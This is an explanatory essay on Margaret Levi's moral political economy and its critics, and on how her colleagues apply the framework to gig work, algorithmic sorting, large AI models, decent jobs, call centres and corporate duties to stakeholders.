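# Margaret Levi's moral political economy and its application to technology and AI

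## What is Levi's moral political economy, and what would it replace?

Margaret Levi is an American political scientist and professor emerita at Stanford University who built her reputation on studies of why people pay taxes and accept military conscription. In 2019 she won the Johan Skytte Prize, one of the highest honours in political science. By then she was directing Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences (CASBS), where she led a programme to work out what should succeed neoliberalism, the market-centred framework that Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan brought into government in the 1980s.

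Levi sets out her position mainly in *A Moral Political Economy* (2021), a short book she wrote with Federica Carugati, a scholar of ancient Greek institutions. They define a moral political economy as the rules that structure economic and political life, together with the norms, values and goals on which those rules rest. The rules set what governments, companies and citizens owe one another, and the values determine which conduct people accept as legitimate. Carugati and Levi use "moral" as a description rather than as praise, so every economy has a moral political economy. Neoliberalism is one, and Levi wants to replace it with another.

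Carugati and Levi describe neoliberalism as putting freedom first, where freedom means the absence of interference, above all by government in business. On this view, firms should maximise profit, and governments should protect property and build the infrastructure that markets will not supply. Lightly regulated capitalism will then benefit everybody who works. Carugati and Levi admit that the label is contested, and in a footnote they apply it to supply-side economics, the Chicago School, many later versions of Keynesianism and almost all of neoclassical economics. This definition is so broad that it is hard to say what would count as replacing neoliberalism.

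They keep freedom as a central value but broaden it beyond non-interference to include Franklin Roosevelt's four freedoms (of speech and worship, from want and fear), the freedom to develop one's capabilities, and freedom from domination by other people. They aim for relational equality, an idea they take from philosophers such as Elizabeth Anderson, in which people treat one another with respect, listen to one another and tolerate no domination. Relational equality doesn't mean equal incomes. Everyone needs enough resources to avoid depending on somebody more powerful, but in the authors' view that does not necessarily require wholesale redistribution. Levi wants to revise capitalist democracy, not abolish capitalism.

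### The argument and its evidence

Margaret Levi and Zachary Ugolnik, who led the CASBS programme together, reduce the book to four claims in *Mobilizing in the Interest of Others* (2023). Some of these claims have much more evidence behind them than others.

Carugati and Levi begin by arguing that political economic frameworks have changed before, so the present one is not a fact of nature. Over two centuries, capitalist democracies extended the vote, built social insurance after wars and depression, and then gave up Keynesian economic management when stagflation discredited it. Each framework, they argue, made its prescriptions look like descriptions of how people behave. This history is hard to dispute, but it gives less support to their forecast that failures over the pandemic, hunger, climate change and racial injustice would probably topple neoliberalism too. Cornelissen (2025), in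 *Neoliberalism and Its Hegemonic Crisis*, criticises earlier scholarship for declaring neoliberalism dead too soon. Phenomenal World (2025), a political economy publication, reported, however, that policymakers now talk openly about industrial policy, which they used to dismiss as "picking winners". Both observations can be true because the label "neoliberalism" covers so much. For example, a government can subsidise chip factories without giving the people who work in them any more say than before.

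Levi also criticizes homo economicus, the model of a person as an individual who weighs only personal costs and benefits. Part of her argument draws on her own historical work. In her *Johan Skytte Prize Speech*, Levi (2019) recalled that in the world wars young men in Ontario volunteered in large numbers and went on to support conscription, while Quebec resisted it. Soldiers from both provinces ran the same risks, and she attributed the difference to trust, since French-speaking Canadians believed that the federal government kept breaking the terms of confederation.

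Economists have added experimental evidence suggesting that generosity and fairness grow where people have to cooperate for a living. In *Foundations of an Expanded Community of Fate*, Bowles and Carlin (2023) cite games run in 15 small-scale societies, and a comparison of Brazilian ocean fishers, who work in large crews, with lake fishers, who work alone and compete. They also cite evidence that policies that assume people are selfish can backfire. Paying for blood may reduce donations, at least among men, and some Germans who supported voluntary COVID-19 vaccination were much less keen once the government required it.

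This is the best supported of the four claims, though it implies less than Levi sometimes suggests. Carugati and Levi grant that social animals are not always kind, and that cooperation needs institutions to sustain it. Levi never gave up rational choice theory, and describes her method as game theory adjusted for norms, emotions and communities. Defenders of markets also need not assume that people are selfish, because the argument that prices gather information no planner could collect works just as well for generous people.

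Levi and Ugolnik also object to measuring a society's success by GDP, the total value of what an economy produces, because it ignores how unequally wealth and well-being are spread. They would replace it with flourishing and relational equality, but they give little evidence here and no replacement index. Jenna Bednar, a network member at the University of Michigan, proposes four pillars of flourishing (dignity, community, beauty and sustainability) in *Creating a New Moral Political Economy* (2023), the Dædalus issue that came out of the programme. It is not obvious how a finance ministry would trade one pillar against another.

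Growth has also made people better off. Cuéllar (2023), in *Reimagining Political Economy Without “Yanking on a Thread before It’s Ready”*, reminds Levi and Ugolnik that average living standards have improved dramatically since the early 1800s and that many people still live in crushing poverty. Even Bowles and Carlin, who are sympathetic, call a revival of economic dynamism essential for dealing with climate change. It is easy to accept that GDP leaves important things out, but Carugati and Levi also want societies to move beyond growth as an end, and they mostly assert this rather than argue for it.

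Levi also argues that societies should redesign their institutions to support cooperation and relational equality. In the later part of the book, Carugati and Levi compare ways of organising people, from hunter-gatherer bands to online communities. *À quoi doit ressembler le monde d’après ?* (Vandenberghe, 2021), a French review of the book, summarises their finding that cooperation with little hierarchy needs clear rules of engagement, some flexibility in norms and firm sanctions. The book ends with a thought experiment modelled on democratic Athens, in which assemblies of citizens drawn by lot might allocate budgets, write constitutions or regulate algorithms. Levi and Ugolnik treat how to extend cooperation beyond small groups as an open problem, and the closest they come to an answer is a study of dockworkers.

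### The dockworkers and the community of fate

A person's community of fate is the people whose futures they see as bound up with their own and for whom they will make sacrifices. Almost everybody has a small one of family and close friends. Levi's proposal depends on an expanded and inclusive community of fate, which extends to strangers who are unlikely ever to reciprocate.

*In the Interest of Others* (Ahlquist and Levi 2013) follows two dockworkers' unions over eighty years, Australia's Waterside Workers Federation and the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU) on the American west coast. Their members gave up working hours for people who could do nothing for them in return. In the 1930s they refused to load scrap iron for Japan, in protest at the occupation of Manchuria. In the late 1940s they refused to load guns on Dutch ships that were going to put down the rebels in Indonesia,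 and in the last decades of apartheid they refused to handle goods for South Africa.

Other unions in the same industry behaved differently, including the International Longshoremen's Association, which also organised dockworkers, so sentiment alone does not explain this. Ahlquist and Levi compared the two activist unions with the Longshoremen's Association and the Teamsters, which actively discouraged political causes unrelated to their own economic interests, according to the University of Washington's *About the Book*. They attributed the difference to leadership and to how the activist unions governed themselves. Leaders were accountable to members and had to deliver what members had joined for, such as better pay and safer work, before asking for anything else. The unions also taught members about events abroad, let them argue over what those events meant, and left the decision to them,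 so that workers could propose or veto a boycott.

Levi tells of a pensioner who followed her and Ahlquist out of a meeting in Sydney. He said he had loved his union leader but never understood the man's communism. When he learned that the guns were for shooting Indonesian rebels, though, he decided that this was not "fair dinkum" and joined the others in refusing to load them. The sense of fairness was his own, but the union gave him a way to learn about the cargo and act with his workmates, and a docker who refused alone would have achieved very little.

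The study has stronger evidence than anecdotes from pensioners. Ahlquist and Levi surveyed ILWU members and compared them with a matched sample of other people on trade, protest, political donations and voting. They also compared members of similar age who had spent different lengths of time in the union, which helps separate the union's effect on its members from differences in who joined. Still, the study covers only four unions in one industry and two countries. Ahlquist and Levi were also close to their subject, and they thank the activist unions for inspiration as well as access. In *Expanding the Community of Fate by Expanding the Community of Care*, Levi (2025) calls the result "a proof of the possible". That seems about right, since the study shows that such a community can exist but leaves open how often one could arise elsewhere.

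A harder problem is that a community of fate can exclude people. Levi and Ugolnik concede that Nazism and apartheid also offered people of different classes a community of fate, based on the supposed superiority of some and enmity towards the rest. The German word for the idea, *Schicksalsgemeinschaft*, has a Nazi history, and Barack Obama cut "community of fate" from a speech when he and his speechwriter discovered this. Levi therefore insists on the words "expanded and inclusive".

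However, these adjectives don't explain how such a community would form. Singh (2023), in *All (Cautiously) Hail—and Scale—Community!*, argues that all communities have boundaries and rank their own members, so that some belong more fully than others. She is responding to Bednar, but she uses Ahlquist and Levi's phrase, and her point applies directly to Levi. Singh does see value in solidarity. She credits national feeling with the founding of Britain's National Health Service and with better social policy in some Indian states, and she cites psychological research finding that love of one's own group need not bring hatred of outsiders. She also cites research in which appeals to universal identities were weaker than appeals to national ones. That finding may be more awkward for Levi, who hopes for a community that could in principle include almost the whole world. The dockworkers acted in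 solidarity with people overseas, but they did so through a union with dues and a limited membership.

### How one framework gives way to another

Levi named her theory of how change happens after Frances Perkins, the first woman to serve in a US president's cabinet. In her account, a crisis and a popular movement create an opportunity for change. People who have worked out their ideas in advance can then use it, provided that political leaders adopt those ideas and build them into the structure of government. Carugati and Levi add the struggle for power, in which rising economic elites press for new rules when the old ones no longer serve them.

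Perkins and her allies were ready with workplace safety laws after the Triangle Shirtwaist Factory fire in New York in 1911. When the Great Depression came, she had designs for social insurance and labour protection, and she was pivotal in passing the Social Security and National Labor Relations Acts under Roosevelt. Milton Friedman also prepared policies in advance, from the opposite political side. He and other economists formed the Mont Pelerin Society to combat Keynesian thinking, and developed policies such as monetarism and school vouchers. Thatcher and Reagan later had a programme to offer a public tired of bureaucracy. Both Perkins and Friedman tied their policies to a moral story, hers about a society that looks after the needy and his about individuals whose free choices bring prosperity for all.

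These two successes illustrate the importance of having ideas ready more than they test it. A test would also need cases in which someone had the ideas ready when a crisis arrived, but little changed. Levi's own programme is close to such a case. Levi and Ugolnik report that the Biden administration took on several of its participants, including Heather Boushey and Jennifer Harris, and tried to implement some of their proposals. They also wrote, in early 2023, that the new economic thinking had not spread widely and that the social movement behind it was not yet fully formed.

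In 2020 Levi predicted that the pandemic would produce an expanded and inclusive community of fate. Five years later she wrote that she had been wrong, because politicians in the United States and many other countries had used the emergency to deepen divisions. Her theory is consistent with this outcome, since it does not imply that a crisis alone is enough to create such a community, but the failed prediction makes it less useful for predicting what the next crisis will bring. She has since looked for common ground in care, reasoning that nearly everyone gives or needs it at some point.

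### The Stanford programme and its money

CASBS began the programme Creating a New Moral Political Economy in 2018. It grew into a network of over 100 academics, journalists, public officials, technologists and members of civil society, according to CASBS's *Moral Political Economy*. Its most substantial joint product is the Winter 2023 issue of Dædalus, the journal of the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, which Levi edited with the political scientist Henry Farrell. The issue has eleven main essays, each with two short responses, and it contains much of the framework's work on technology, written by people other than Levi. Farrell and Marion Fourcade wrote on high-tech modernism, their name for the use of machine learning algorithms to organise social, economic and political life. Ahlquist wrote on decent jobs, in which workers have lasting influence over the terms of their work, and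 Rebecca Henderson on moral firms, which treat profit as a means to human flourishing.

The principal funders were the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a large California philanthropy, and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. Hewlett made at least three grants, which together come to $422,805. Its *For The New Moral Economy Project* (2017) records $100,000 for an initial workshop, its *Framework For A Moral Economy Project* (2019) records another $100,000, and a Hewlett page of the same title (2021) records $222,805 over two years. These grants were small parts of a larger effort. Inside Philanthropy's *For Decades, Philanthropy Pushed Neoliberalism. Can It Help Society Move Past It?* (2020) describes a two-year, $10 million Hewlett programme called Beyond Neoliberalism.

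Hoffman gave $300,000. CASBS's *Moral Political Economy Project Gets Boost* reports that he was then a partner in the venture capital firm Greylock and sat on Microsoft's board. He and Levi had served together on the board of the Berggruen Institute, another funder. Money also came from the Ford Foundation, an anonymous donor and Bloomberg Beta, a venture capital fund. Technology investors therefore helped to fund a programme that asks, among other things, whether technology companies have too much power. Even so, one critical response in the Dædalus issue uses the American technology industry to argue that regulation may work better than waiting for firms to reform themselves.

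### Objections to the whole approach

Most published responses to the framework came from contributors to Dædalus, which publishes by invitation only. Those who responded to Levi and her colleagues there were largely friendly to the project.

Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, is also sympathetic but doubts that any single paradigm can do what Levi asks of this one. He argues that bond traders and young people choosing a career face different pressures, so a theory that fits one group may fail the other. He would prefer families of partly compatible theories, with policies that governments test locally and can reverse. He also expects goals to clash. Wider participation can slow urgent decisions, and a community's claim to redress for past wrongs may block an infrastructure project that others want. Levi and Ugolnik give some thought to such conflicts when they discuss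 zero-sum thinking, but they mainly hope to persuade people that their interests overlap. They offer no rule for deciding who gives way when interests diverge.

Criticism from outside the network has come mainly from the left. Vandenberghe welcomes the book's attention to power but finds the rest too tame. He calls it mainstream and positivist, and objects that it ignores the feminist literature on the ethics of care and never argues for a world after capitalism. He reads it as written for enlightened American elites. Levi's later work on care partly addresses the first omission. The objection about capitalism still applies, though she would probably accept it as a description, since she set out to reform capitalist democracy.

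In *Inderjeet Parmar on the Hewlett Foundation*, Parmar (2026), a professor of international politics in London, criticizes the funder. He argues that Hewlett manages crises on behalf of the corporate order that causes them by paying for limited reforms, drawing critics into elite networks and leaving private capital in charge. He singles out the foundation's post-neoliberal work and names Jennifer Harris, who took part in the CASBS project while she was at Hewlett. His summary does not mention Levi or CASBS. A donor's motives cannot make an argument false, but they can affect which arguments get heard. This matters somewhat for Levi's theory of change, which depends on who has ideas ready and whom people in power listen to.

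Market liberals object to critics of neoliberalism on different grounds. The Argument's *The postliberal war on economics* accuses the postliberal right of blaming markets for almost every social ill without understanding economics. Levi is not the target, and she knows the discipline well, having worked for years alongside economists and economic historians. But a label that covers almost all of neoclassical economics is open to the same complaint. A market liberal could also ask how much a revised capitalism would reduce growth, particularly for the very poor, and neither the book nor the essay with Ugolnik offers an estimate.

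## What does it say about the power of algorithms and about who gains from AI?

Levi herself has written little about AI. Near the start of their book, Carugati and Levi say that machine learning raises concerns about fairness, human autonomy and the future of work, but they do not develop the point there. They also say that inequality of agency and power is rising along with income inequality, and they describe unions as an important source of workers' voice. Levi's colleagues have done most of the work applying these ideas to algorithms. Her own main contribution is an earlier paper about people who find work through online platforms.

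### Gig work as piecework

*Examining Crowd Work and Gig Work Through The Historical Lens of Piecework* (Alkhatib, Bernstein and Levi, 2017) compares platform work with piecework, the older practice of paying people for what they produce rather than for their time. Crowd workers do small online tasks, such as labelling data on Amazon Mechanical Turk, while gig workers drive, clean or deliver through companies such as Uber. Levi and her co-authors, two Stanford computer scientists, asked how complex this work could become, how finely companies could divide it, and what it would mean for workers. For each question, they identified what had driven or limited piecework, asked whether computers had changed it, and made a prediction. They collected no new data, so their predictions depend on how well the comparison holds.

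Piecework could produce complex results from simple labour. In the nineteenth century George Airy divided the calculations behind navigation tables into steps that teenagers with basic mathematics could do. Two of them did each calculation and a third person compared the answers. But employers could pay by the piece only for work they could measure and check, which ruled out work such as scientific research. Alkhatib and colleagues expected software to extend piecework to more complex work, though still within limits. A driver with a map app no longer needs to memorise London's streets, but judging a logo is still a matter of taste.

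The paper found that computers had removed an old obstacle to dividing work, the difficulty of measuring it. Early twentieth-century managers timed workers with stopwatches, whereas a platform can record every click. The remaining limit is human attention, since people work worse without context and piece rates don't pay them for time spent looking for the next task. The paper predicted that companies would train people in very narrow specialisms, as factories did with women during the Second World War.

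The prediction about workers bears most directly on Levi's later work. Pieceworkers eventually organised, and the paper treats the 1888 strike by London's match-girls as a turning point for British trade unions. Platform workers find it harder to organise because they are scattered and often anonymous, many work part-time, and they have no factory gate to block when others ignore a strike. The paper predicted that these conditions would limit collective action until workers had their own platforms to coordinate through. The related Stanford project, *Collective Action and Governance in an Online Piecework Economy*, planned to build one that gig workers would govern themselves.

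Alkhatib and colleagues expected both good and bad outcomes, perhaps with flexible online careers in rich countries and a large unskilled workforce in poorer ones. But they mostly considered algorithms that manage workers, and gave little attention to the possibility that algorithms would do the work themselves. This is a serious gap because language models can now do much of the transcription and labelling that crowd workers used to do.

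### Categories that people cannot see

*The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (Farrell and Fourcade, 2023) begins with the political scientist James Scott's account of bureaucracy. Scott argued that states sorted people and places into simple categories so that officials could act on them. For instance, states imposed surnames to collect taxes. Machine learning also sorts people, but its categories can be much narrower, and they change with people's behaviour. Netflix places each viewer in one of more than two thousand "microcommunities", and the viewer's next few choices can change that placement.

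Algorithms allocate things, as markets do. Instead of adjusting prices, a platform's algorithm adjusts which posts, adverts or offers reach which people, according to how they responded to earlier ones. The company chooses what the algorithm maximises, but because nobody seems to be giving orders, users can easily think the results reflect their own wishes. Social media companies generally choose engagement, which keeps people scrolling past adverts, while Amazon cares more about sales.

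People who know how an institution classifies them can accept the category, dispute its boundaries or organise against it, and officials sometimes change it in response. Farrell and Fourcade argue that machine learning replaces much of this process with a closed loop, in which software assigns people to categories without their knowledge, records how they react and reclassifies them.

Their main example is credit in the United States. Until the 1970s, lenders routinely judged applicants by sex, race or marital status, or refused to lend in poor and mainly Black neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining. The prejudice was blatant and easy to see on a map. After the law forbade such discrimination, lenders turned to scores that estimated each person's risk. Rejected applicants now had individual scores, which were harder to dispute and made their common cause with other rejected applicants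 less obvious. Machine learning then added weaker signals, such as the average battery level of an applicant's phone. Racial disparities can persist under these methods, but they are harder to see.

The example matters for Levi's project because people can hardly form a community of fate, in which they see their futures as bound together, if they don't know who shares their situation. Residents of a redlined neighbourhood knew who their neighbours were, but people with flat phone batteries have no reason to meet. Still, Farrell and Fourcade concede that democracies often ignored complaints about the old categories too, especially from marginalised groups. They also give no figures on who received loans under each system or on what terms. Their account therefore supports a claim about how easily people can contest a decision, but doesn't show whether borrowers were better off before.

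danah boyd, a technology researcher who writes her name in lower case, thinks Farrell and Fourcade make the change sound too new. In her reply, boyd (2023), in *The Structuring Work of Algorithms*, describes software that assigns shifts to workers. Such software could start from the hours that workers want. Employers are the ones who buy it, though, so it commonly keeps people below the hours at which they would qualify for benefits, and it may mix up shifts so that colleagues never get to know one another well enough to unionise. On this account the trouble lies in who controls the software, and making it transparent would not be enough. boyd also warns that an algorithm can disadvantage people in ways that match no legal category such as race or sex, which leaves discrimination law with little to work on.

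William Janeway, an economist and venture capitalist, points out two technical limits of algorithms in *High-Tech Modernism* (2023). Larger datasets contain vastly more false correlations, which makes real causes harder to find, and a pattern's meaning depends on the context in which people produced the data. Today's language models handle context far better than this suggests, but the warning about causes still applies to systems that score borrowers or prisoners seeking parole.

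Janeway also says that Farrell and Fourcade should have paid more attention to work. He argues that machine learning extends the automation of routine tasks to jobs in the middle third of the pay scale and lets companies buy labour in small amounts as they need it. Karl Polanyi described a "double movement", in which society pushes back against the spread of markets. Janeway doesn't claim that this has happened yet, but he hopes that the revival of antitrust law and new scrutiny of gig work are signs of it.

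### Large models and forecasts of superintelligence

Farrell has since extended the argument to the models behind chatbots. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argued that people should think of these models less as intelligent agents than as a way of using information other people have accumulated, much as they use libraries or markets. Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi developed the political side of the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, published in May 2026.

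Their central concept is the coarse-graining, a simplified picture of something complex that keeps some details and discards the rest. Prices and census categories are coarse-grainings, and they argue that a language model is one too, because it compresses an enormous body of text. What a simplification leaves out can determine who gains and who loses. In nineteenth-century Chicago, grain merchants sorted wheat into a few broad grades. This made trade easier, but the owners of grain elevators learned to mix just enough good grain into a poor batch to reach a higher grade, and they kept the profit. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how a technical-looking system was losing them money. Farrell and Shalizi expect citizens to have the same difficulty with AI.

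They also argue that statistical models gain accuracy on common cases by losing it on rare ones. An official who meets a strange case may rethink what a rule is for, while an algorithm may apply what it learned in training with misplaced confidence. A model that summarises public comments on a proposed regulation will find the common themes but may miss the one comment that points out a new problem.

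Farrell and Shalizi doubt that AI will give rulers a bureaucracy that does exactly what they order, as some enthusiasts hope and some critics fear. Officials constantly weigh goals that have no common measure, such as military production against civilian needs in wartime, and no algorithm can calculate the right balance. Subordinates will also learn to mislead the new systems, just as Chinese provincial officials have long manipulated economic statistics. Farrell and Shalizi make only a "hesitant bet" that bureaucracies using AI will be harder to control than either the enthusiasts or the critics expect. They accept that AI could make many administrative tasks more efficient and bring together knowledge scattered across a large organisation.

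They take a much firmer position on superintelligence. They trace the idea of a "Singularity", in which AI rapidly surpasses people and transforms the human condition, to 1990s science fiction, and call it a scandal that the idea still shapes debate. They want people to discuss what AI is doing to existing institutions rather than whether such a transformation is coming. In a keynote published as *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell discussed their view alongside two others, the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid progress and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's "normal technology" view.

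Progress in 2026 has made the dismissal harder to defend. AI systems now write complex software and prove new mathematical results with little human help. Companies run these models as agents that carry out long series of actions, which makes it less useful to think of them mainly as libraries. An idea's origin in science fiction has no bearing on whether it is true. Farrell and Shalizi say they did not set out to test forecasts of superintelligence against their approach.

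Their point about conflicting goals holds up better. A computer can check a proof but not whether a city should spend its money on buses or clinics. This resembles the limit that Levi and her co-authors found in piecework. But human officials can't calculate the right balance either. They settle for something good enough, and AI might replace many of them by doing that equally well. That would leave open whose goals the system should serve, which would matter more if AI became very powerful.

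### Decent jobs and the value of a say

John Ahlquist, who wrote about dockworkers with Levi, defines a decent job by whether workers have lasting influence over its terms (*Making Decent Jobs*, 2023). Most discussion of "good jobs" instead lists desirable features such as decent pay, safety and predictable hours. Ahlquist objects that people want different things from a job, and that such lists leave it to managers or officials to provide what is on them. A firm that treats its staff well may have to compete with others that don't, and the bargaining power that workers gain when unemployment is low can disappear in the next recession.

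Ahlquist relies mainly on research by the legal scholar Tom Tyler and his collaborators, who found that people cooperate more with an organisation when they consider its procedures fair and transparent. Arbitrary procedures have the opposite effect, even when the decision favours the worker. Ahlquist explains that people value fair procedures partly as a sign of respect. This connects his argument to relational equality, in which people respect one another and nobody dominates anybody else. If AI made a company far more productive and a government shared the proceeds through taxes and benefits, the company's workers could be comfortable and still have software set their hours, score their conversations and dismiss them, with no way to object. Income would still matter, because someone with savings can afford to leave a bad employer, but it would not give those who stay any say in these decisions.

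Ahlquist argues that employers and workers keep bargaining long after they sign a contract, because no contract can cover everything in advance. A company might introduce AI monitoring partway through someone's employment, for example. His argument answers the possible objection that workers accept an employer's authority when they take the job.

The west coast dockworkers are an example of workers gaining influence. In the early 1930s a dockworker never knew whether he would have work the next day, and giving the hiring boss part of his wages might improve his chances. After the 1934 strike, the workers' new union set up a hiring hall that rotated jobs among them and was largely under their control. Although Ahlquist doesn't make the comparison, the hall assigned work just as boyd's scheduling software does, but with the workers in charge of the rules.

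Ahlquist acknowledges that this would be hard to repeat. Unions have usually grown out of a shared occupation or employer, and technology weakens both. Companies divide jobs into tasks, assign some to algorithms and spread the rest across several countries, while subcontracting can hide that two people work for the same firm. American labour law makes new forms of organisation difficult, but workers can't get it changed without the political strength that such organisations would give them. Ahlquist sees some promise in mutual aid, in which workers form networks to provide one another with benefits such as childcare or insurance, and later use those networks to bargain. The labour organiser Michelle Miller is more hopeful in her reply, *Mutual Aid as Spiritual Sustenance*, where she sees a shared working-class identity emerging from insecure work.

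Ahlquist hardly discusses a further difficulty. Workers can bargain because an employer needs them, and mutual aid will not restore that power if AI can do the whole job more cheaply. Workers might still win protections through politics, but surveys he cites suggest that most Americans would rather their workplace organisations stayed out of politics.

In *Eudaimonic Jobs*, the economist Suresh Naidu (2023) defines decent work more simply, as work that workers think is valued by people they value. High pay is one sign that work is valued, but people also raise children and volunteer without it. Naidu doubts that workplace democracy can do much in such a fragmented labour market. He suggests three routes to decent work: strong demand for labour with good wages, income support for people who do unpaid work, and paying citizens to take part in government, similar to a longer, better-paid jury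 service.

The tests can give different results. A nurse whose patients admire her passes Naidu's test even if she has no influence over her shifts, so his test misses much of the domination that concerns Levi. But Naidu's proposals are better suited to a world with little demand for human labour, because two of them don't depend on private employers wanting to hire anyone. He doesn't estimate their cost.

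### The case of call centres

Call centres are a useful test case because chatbots compete directly with call-centre workers. Janeway mentions call centres in passing, but Levi and her colleagues have not analysed them in detail, so what follows is an application of their ideas rather than their own conclusions.

CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) reports that automation is starting to take over tasks from outsourcing workers in both countries. But The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the wider outsourcing industry in the Philippines is still growing. It employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and earned US$40 billion.

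Both can be true if companies automate some tasks while sending more of the remaining work abroad. AI may even help them send it, since companies can trade labour across borders more easily when technology reduces language barriers, as the economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026). Other experts think that human agents keep their jobs because AI still has weaknesses. These explanations imply different futures, since better AI would remove the weaknesses but might make hiring abroad even easier. The Philippines also shows signs of strain. Ammachchi (2026), in *The Philippine Paradox*, found revenue rising while job growth slowed, and The Straits Times identifies entry-level openings as the main challenge.

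Someone using Levi's framework would count jobs, but would also ask who decides whether AI advises agents, grades them or replaces them, and whether an agent can see and challenge a bad score. They would ask how much of the growing revenue reaches the staff. They would also track the people who leave, to see whether their next jobs pay as well and give them any more say.

The solidarity with strangers that Levi hopes for is harder for call-centre workers than it was for the dockworkers who refused to load guns for use in Indonesia. The dockworkers were not competing with Indonesians for work, whereas American and Filipino call-centre workers often compete with each other. *US plans to curb the call centre industry* (The Star, 2026) describes the Philippines and India preparing to fight American restrictions. A union in the US or the Philippines would find it easier to defend its own members'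 jobs than to agree on rules for AI that helped workers in both countries.

The framework can't predict how many of these jobs will survive, or how soon AI will be able to handle the calls that still need a person. Both depend on technical progress, costs and law, and Levi offers no model of how these interact. The framework also gives no way to compare gains in income with losses of voice. A young Filipina may gladly take a closely monitored job that pays better than anything else nearby. The job is not decent by Ahlquist's definition, but she could still be worse off if it disappeared.

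## What do technology companies owe to people other than their shareholders?

A company that scores its call-centre agents with software can often decide whether to let them appeal against a bad score. Shareholder primacy is the view that managers should run a company for its shareholders' financial benefit. On that view, managers should allow appeals if the law requires it or if agents who feel fairly treated work better, but not simply because they owe the agents a hearing.

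The best-known defence of putting shareholders first is Milton Friedman's *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), which argued that a manager is an employee of the company's owners, who usually want to make as much money as they can within the rules of their society. Friedman counted both law and ethical custom among those rules. Suppose a manager spends more on reducing pollution than the law or the company's own interests require. The money comes from shareholders through lower returns, customers through higher prices or workers through lower wages, and any of them could have given it to the same cause themselves. Friedman argued that the manager is in effect collecting a tax and deciding how to spend it, although no voter elected him.

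Friedman also doubted that managers would spend the money well, since knowing how to run a company doesn't make someone an expert on inflation. To people who thought social problems too urgent to wait for politics, he replied that they had failed to persuade a majority and were trying to get their way undemocratically. This part of his argument doesn't depend on markets working well, so market failures don't refute it. He allowed exceptions for sole owners, who may spend their own money as they like, and for corporations founded for a charitable purpose, such as running a hospital, whose managers should serve that purpose.

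Carugati and Levi treat profit maximisation as a neoliberal prescription rather than a fact about what firms are. They connect the duties that companies, governments and citizens owe one another to an older idea of moral economy, in which landlords and peasants had obligations to each other outside the market, and people felt entitled to resist perceived violations of their rights. It follows that shareholders' claims also rest on rules that a society has made, and the society can attach duties to those claims. Friedman could accept this and say that a majority should write those duties into law. He and they disagree mainly about what managers owe beyond what the law requires, and his own reference to ethical custom leaves some room for managers to owe more than he would like.

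Levi says little about what technology companies owe to people other than their shareholders, so the detailed case for moral firms comes from Rebecca Henderson. Levi and Ugolnik mention purposeful corporations in only one sentence, which credits Henderson, their colleague, with emphasising the importance of such firms. They also want businesses to organise work differently, but don't say what managers should change. Carugati and Levi rely more on law, citing Elizabeth Anderson's view that equal relations inside a company depend on rules that give workers power.

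### Henderson's moral firms

Henderson (2023) opens *Moral Firms?* with historical examples. In 1639, Boston fined a shopkeeper, Robert Keaine, £200 for charging unreasonable prices. Adam Smith defended the pursuit of gain but expected businesspeople to compete honourably. For thirty years after the Second World War, most large firms claimed to serve all their stakeholders, including workers, customers and communities as well as investors. This history shows that pursuing only profit is a choice, but it does not by itself show that the choice is a bad one.

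Henderson grants that Friedman had a moral case, based on prosperity and freedom. But she argues that maximizing profit maximizes prosperity only when markets are perfectly competitive and prices include harms such as climate change. She adds that firms lobby to rewrite the rules Friedman wanted them to obey. She concludes that a firm exists to support human flourishing and that profit is a means to that end.

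This argument has a gap, because a market failure may be a reason for governments to act rather than managers. Henderson agrees that carbon taxes or regulation would be the most effective way to make firms decarbonise, but replies that many governments are unlikely to pass or enforce such rules, and that firms are too powerful for society to excuse them in the meantime. Friedman would call that an attempt to get round the voters. His objection is stronger where voters have considered a policy and rejected it than where companies have paid to keep it off the agenda.

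Henderson's main example of a firm that already behaves this way is Norsk Gjenvinning, a Norwegian waste company. Erik Osmundsen left private equity to run it because he wanted to turn rubbish into raw materials and so reduce greenhouse gas emissions. He found that the industry was cutting costs by dumping waste illegally. When he announced that his company would obey the law, invest in recycling and raise its prices, half of his senior staff quit, many customers left, and he and his family needed police protection. The investors stayed because they thought the strategy might pay off in the long run. The remaining employees found ways to cut costs, and the company became one of the largest recyclers in Scandinavia.

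The story is impressive, but Friedman could have approved of nearly all of it, since Osmundsen followed the law and his investors expected to profit. Henderson's broader evidence is also compatible with Friedman's view. She reports that pursuing social goals does not reduce financial performance on average, and that recent studies often find a correlation with better performance, perhaps because people work harder for a company they believe in. The correlation may also arise because profitable companies can more easily afford good works. If pursuing social goals reliably increased profits, supporters of shareholder primacy would favor it too. The two views lead to different decisions only when doing right would permanently cost shareholders money.

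Henderson wants changes that would make such sacrifices easier. She would start with audited measures of a firm's social and environmental effects, so that outsiders can hold it to its promises. Many managers wrongly believe the law obliges them to maximise returns. Under Delaware law, which governs many American companies, directors can usually pursue a social purpose if they make a convincing case that it will raise long-term profits, though investors can still replace them.

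Henderson suggests requiring boards to consider other stakeholders, or encouraging firms to become benefit corporations, which must publish a plan for creating public benefit and report on it every year. She admits that this may look weak while investors stay in control. A stronger remedy is to give control to employees, as at the Spanish company Mondragon, or to a foundation, as at the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Norms matter as well as law. German law puts employee representatives on the boards of larger companies, but Henderson also credits the country's powerful labour movement and a broad consensus that firms should look after more than their investors, so another country that copied only the law might get much less from it.

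### Better firms or tighter regulation?

In *Can Firms Act Morally?* (2023), Margaret O'Mara, a historian of Silicon Valley, replies that American technology companies have already tried to act with moral purpose. Hewlett-Packard co-founder David Packard told trainees in 1960 that companies do not exist simply to make money, and Google's founders later stated publicly that one can make money without doing evil. O'Mara thinks they meant it, but these firms ended up serving shareholders extremely well while doing relatively little about products with documented social harms.

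She gives three reasons. Technology companies pay many employees partly in stock, which gives them an interest in the share price and discourages them from protesting. Venture capitalists reward fast growth and market dominance. And companies such as Google and Facebook adopted dual-class shares, which give founders far more votes than their financial stake would. A founder with that much control could choose to act morally at shareholders' expense. O'Mara observes, however, that these founders mostly believe they improve the world by building more products. In the fourth week of the war in Ukraine, for example, Mark Zuckerberg was promoting the metaverse at a technology conference.

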